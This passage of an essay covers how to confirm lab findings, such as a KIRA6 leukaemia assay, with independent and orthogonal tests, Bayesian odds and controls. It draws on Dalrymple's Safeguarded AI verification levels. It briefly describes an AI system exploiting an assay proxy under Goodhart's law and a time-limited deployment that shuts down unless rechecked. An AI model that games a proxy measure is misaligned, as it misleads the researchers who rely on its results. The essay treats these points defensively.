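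In biology, the model's assumptions would include assay results. A proof that some dose of KIRA6 spares healthy cells would depend on the measured concentrations that halve the viability of leukaemia and control cells, so it would be no more reliable than those measurements. If a proof depends on ten measured quantities, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. So a laboratory can't avoid the replication problem by replacing its assay with a proof.

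Dalrymple and colleagues accept empirical evidence but object to relying on tests alone where failures would be dangerous. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. That is a little generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. They also warn that the result might stop applying if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

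Their scale of verifiers has several grades between an ad-hoc test and a proof. Level 2 is a standard set of tests that others can audit. The nearest equivalent for an assay is a registered protocol shared by several laboratories. Level 3 uses a test template filled in at random to cover more cases, much as a laboratory might deliberately vary the cell density or the batch of growth medium. Level 9 is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme, Dalrymple (2024) accepts Levels 7 to 9, which include some estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only with unlimited computation.

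An assay usually has an easier task than a safety test because it checks a narrower claim. A safety specification may cover everything an AI system could do. As Dalrymple points out, a test can reveal a problem, but finding none gives little confidence about untested inputs. The KIRA6 claim concerns the average response of two cell lines at stated doses, which a laboratory can sample directly. The same assay would be poor evidence that KIRA6 harms no healthy tissue, since that claim covers many cell types that nobody tested.

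### How many independent tests

Suppose an AI system proposes a hypothesis with a prior probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds by the test's likelihood ratio. The table uses the earlier ratios of 32 for a clean test and 2.7 for a lenient one.

| Independent positive results in a row | Clean tests | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 12% |
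| 2 | 98% | 28% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 6 | above 99.9% | 95% |
| 8 | above 99.9% | 99.3% |

The number of positive results needed in any other case is log(target odds / prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio), rounded up. For a target of 99 per cent (odds of 99) and a prior of 5 per cent (odds of 1/19), the ratio of target to prior odds is 1,881. This gives 2.2 clean tests or 7.6 lenient ones, which round up to three and eight. With a prior of 1 per cent, the numbers are three and ten.

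Low priors are a practical problem in genetics, where researchers test very many gene variants. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue that even a little replication greatly raises the probability that a finding is true. They cite a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

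Requiring every test to be positive would reject many true hypotheses. With a power of 0.80, a true hypothesis passes three tests in a row 51 per cent of the time and eight in a row only 17 per cent of the time. It is better to count a failure as evidence against the hypothesis. A true hypothesis fails a clean test 20 per cent of the time and a false one 97.5 per cent of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 0.21. Two passes and one failure in clean tests therefore raise a 5 per cent prior to 92 per cent. On this method, a true hypothesis starting from the same prior needs on average about three clean tests, or about 14 lenient ones, to reach 99 per cent.

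By this measure, one clean test is worth between four and five lenient ones. A laboratory should therefore fund the removal of the causes of leniency, such as flexible analysis and miscounted units, before paying for more repeats.

The reason to run a second experiment is that the first may have had a fault that more data would not remove. If chance were the only source of error, there would be little reason to run separate tests. Two tests without such faults would together pass 0.0625 per cent of false hypotheses and 64 per cent of true ones. By the usual normal approximation, one experiment twice the size of either, with its threshold set to pass the same share of false hypotheses, would pass 77 per cent of true ones.

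### When every test shares the same flaw

The numbers in the table apply only if the tests are independent, meaning that a false hypothesis that passed the first test is no more likely than any other false hypothesis to pass the second. The tests are not independent if KIRA6 interferes with the colour reaction, because it will do so in every run.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance, written s, that a flaw of this kind makes the assay respond as if the hypothesis were true. With a clean test, the likelihood ratio after n positive results is then

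1 / (s + (1 − s)/32ⁿ)

The second term in the brackets soon becomes negligible as n grows, and the ratio approaches 1/s, which is 20. Multiplying prior odds of 1/19 by 20 gives odds of about 1.05, so no number of repeats can raise the probability above about 51 per cent. Ioannidis gave an equivalent limit in a 2007 reply to critics, with bias in place of the flaw.

A flaw that makes every run positive is different, because it can lower the probability as the positive results accumulate:

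| Positive results in a row | No shared flaw | 5% chance of a flaw that imitates a real effect | 5% chance of a flaw that makes every run positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| 2 | 98% | 51% | 41% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 51% | 36% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 51% | 14% |

The last column falls because the tests have a power of 0.80, so a real effect would produce ten positive results in a row only 11 per cent of the time. A perfect record is then a sign that something is wrong with the assay. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same pattern in police identity parades in *Too good to be true* (2016). They assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent. They also allowed a 1 per cent chance that the parade was biased, so that 90 per cent of witnesses would pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number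 of unanimous witnesses could make guilt 95 per cent certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

If the real effect is large, the power is close to 1 and an unbroken run of positives is expected. Consistent results are a reason for distrust only when they agree better than the assay's known variation allows.

Researchers used a cell line called MDA-MB-435 for decades as a model of breast cancer, until genetic profiling matched it to a melanoma line called M14. Laboratories using the line had the same mislabelled cells, so their agreement was not evidence about breast cancer. A shared protocol can cause the same problem. If all three Brazilian laboratories had missed the thousandfold error in their protocol's drug concentration, their results could have agreed and all been wrong.

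The remedy is an orthogonal assay, which tests the same claim by a different physical or biological method. For KIRA6, a laboratory could count the surviving cells under a microscope, using a dye that enters only dead cells. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same principle in engineering. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, both will fail at most once in n² times.

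Suppose each of three methods has an independent 5 per cent chance of a flaw that imitates a real effect. Three positive runs of one method would raise the probability that a hypothesis is true from 5 per cent to 51 per cent, while one positive run of each method would raise it to 99 per cent.

That calculation holds only if the methods share no flaw, but the microscope and the colour test would both give misleading results if the tube of KIRA6 contained the wrong compound. A 1 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all the methods limits the probability to 84 per cent, however many methods the laboratory uses. To raise it above that, the laboratory also has to change the source of the cells and of the compound.

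Shared flaws matter even more when an AI system proposes a long list of compounds. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds. Ten kill the cells, 20 only interfere with the colour reaction, and the rest do nothing. A clean assay would pick out about eight of the real ones, all 20 interfering ones, and 24 of the inactive ones by chance. If the laboratory repeats the same assay on these 52, about 27 will pass again, and 24 per cent of those will be real. If it uses a different method for the second round, about 7.5 will pass, and 85 per cent of those will be real.

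The problem can get worse if the system learns from the assay's results, because it will tend to propose more compounds like the 20 false positives. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this risk, known as Goodhart's law, for safety specifications. A stand-in measure can track the real goal well in ordinary use but stop tracking it once a system starts to optimise the measure.

### A procedure for confirming a result

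Before the second experiment, the laboratory should write down the hypothesis, the smallest effect that would matter, and how it will analyze the data. For KIRA6, the claim might use the earlier threefold margin between KG-1a and control cells, measured after three days over a stated range of doses. If nobody can describe a result that would count against the claim, it isn't ready for testing. If someone changes the threshold or the rules for excluding data after seeing the results, the experiment becomes exploratory, and the laboratory needs a new one to confirm the claim.

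The **experimental unit** in this case is a separate run, with freshly grown cells and a freshly diluted drug. An analysis with more data points than runs has used the wrong unit.

**Each way the assay could mislead needs its own control.** The negative control is the solvent without the drug, and the positive control is a drug known to kill these cells. If the positive control doesn't kill them, the run is uninformative and doesn't count as a negative result. Another useful control is to add KIRA6 to cell-free wells where the reagent has already changed colour. If the reading drops, KIRA6 is interfering with the measurement. A compound could also slow the chemistry inside living cells without killing them, and only a different method would detect that.

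Running inactive compounds through the same procedure shows how often it gives false positives. If 60 of them all test negative, the false-positive rate is probably below 5 per cent. With a power of 0.80, the likelihood ratio is then at least 16. If ten of the 60 test positive, the ratio is only about 5, and the laboratory should find out why before it tests anything else.

**The operators should be blinded.** The Co-Scientist team objected that whoever prepares the doses has to know which drug it is, but a colleague who takes no other part in the experiment can fill coded tubes with stock solutions of equal concentration. The code should stay sealed until the team has decided which readings to exclude. The blinding fails if the operators can guess which compound is which, perhaps because one is coloured.

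The second experiment should be large enough to detect the smallest effect worth pursuing, because the first estimate may be several times too high. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 0.80 power takes about 64 units in each of two separate groups. Few laboratories can run that many cultures, but comparing treated and control cultures from the same day removes much of the noise. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, nine pairs are enough.

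The claim passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above the smallest effect that matters. If the whole interval lies below that effect, the claim fails. If the interval includes it, the experiment was too small to be conclusive, and the laboratory should do more runs. It should plan for these extra runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false-positive rate.

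A second laboratory repeating the assay should obtain its own cells and compound and receive a full written protocol, but not the first laboratory's results. If it finds no effect although its positive control works, the two laboratories can exchange materials. If the effect then appears in both laboratories with the first laboratory's cells but not with the second's, the cells probably differ. If it appears only in the first laboratory, whichever cells are used, the cause is more likely to be the equipment, the handling or an undocumented step. An effect that depends on one batch of cells may be real, but the claim should be limited to that batch.

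If the colour test shows an effect and the microscope does not, the laboratory can defend only the claim that KIRA6 lowers the colour signal. When interference is the main worry, it is sensible to try a different method before looking for another laboratory, because changing the method may take a week in the same building, while finding another laboratory may take months.

Changing the assay method also does not test the explanation for the result. To check that KIRA6 works through IRE1α, a laboratory could delete the gene for IRE1α from the cells. If KIRA6 kills the altered cells just as well, it must be acting on something else.

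### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Ioannidis criticised the habit of claiming conclusive findings from a single statistically significant study, but a single study can be enough to justify an inexpensive next step. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* treats preclinical research as a diagnostic test that decides which findings go forward. It counts 17 completed replication studies from the cancer biology project, of which five reproduced important parts of the original papers, four did not, six were equivocal and two were impossible to interpret. If half the equivocal ones succeeded on another attempt, eight of the 15 interpretable studies (53 per cent) would go forward. That may be good enough to justify another experiment, but not a large clinical trial.

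Suppose that acting on a false claim loses L and acting on a true one gains G. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability that the claim is true is greater than L/(L + G). The losses and gains in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | Loss if false, relative to gain if true | Probability needed | What could reach it from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a second experiment | 1 to 20 | 5% | One positive result, even from a lenient test |
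| Start a project based on the compound | 1 to 1 | 50% | Two clean positive results, preferably by different methods |
| Take a step that nobody can undo | 99 to 1 | 99% | One clean positive result from each of three independent methods |

If there is a 5 per cent chance that all runs of a method share a flaw, two clean runs only just reach the 50 per cent needed for the second decision. No number of further runs of that method can reach the third threshold.

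For KIRA6, the earlier estimate of about 60 per cent, which assumed three separate runs, is high enough to justify a second experiment. A clean success would raise the estimate to 98 per cent, and a clean failure would lower it to 24 per cent. The 98 per cent would apply only to the claim that the assay's signal falls more in KG-1a cells than in the control cells, because any interference with the colour reaction would recur in the second experiment.

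The evidence also has to concern the outcome at stake. More cell tests could not have revealed binimetinib's limited efficacy in patients. Before anyone gives a compound to patients, the laboratory therefore needs evidence about its safety and its effect on the disease. The same applies if an AI system can act on assay results without a person checking them, for example by ordering a larger batch of the compound. Dalrymple and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer of a dangerous AI system once the risk passes a certain threshold. A laboratory could likewise require whoever proposes an irreversible step to supply the independent evidence.

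Making the step reversible can also help. One proposal in the framework is to deploy an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. Similarly, an early clinical trial may start with a few people at low doses and stop at the first sign of harm. Each stage puts less at risk, so it requires less certainty than giving the drug to everyone at once.
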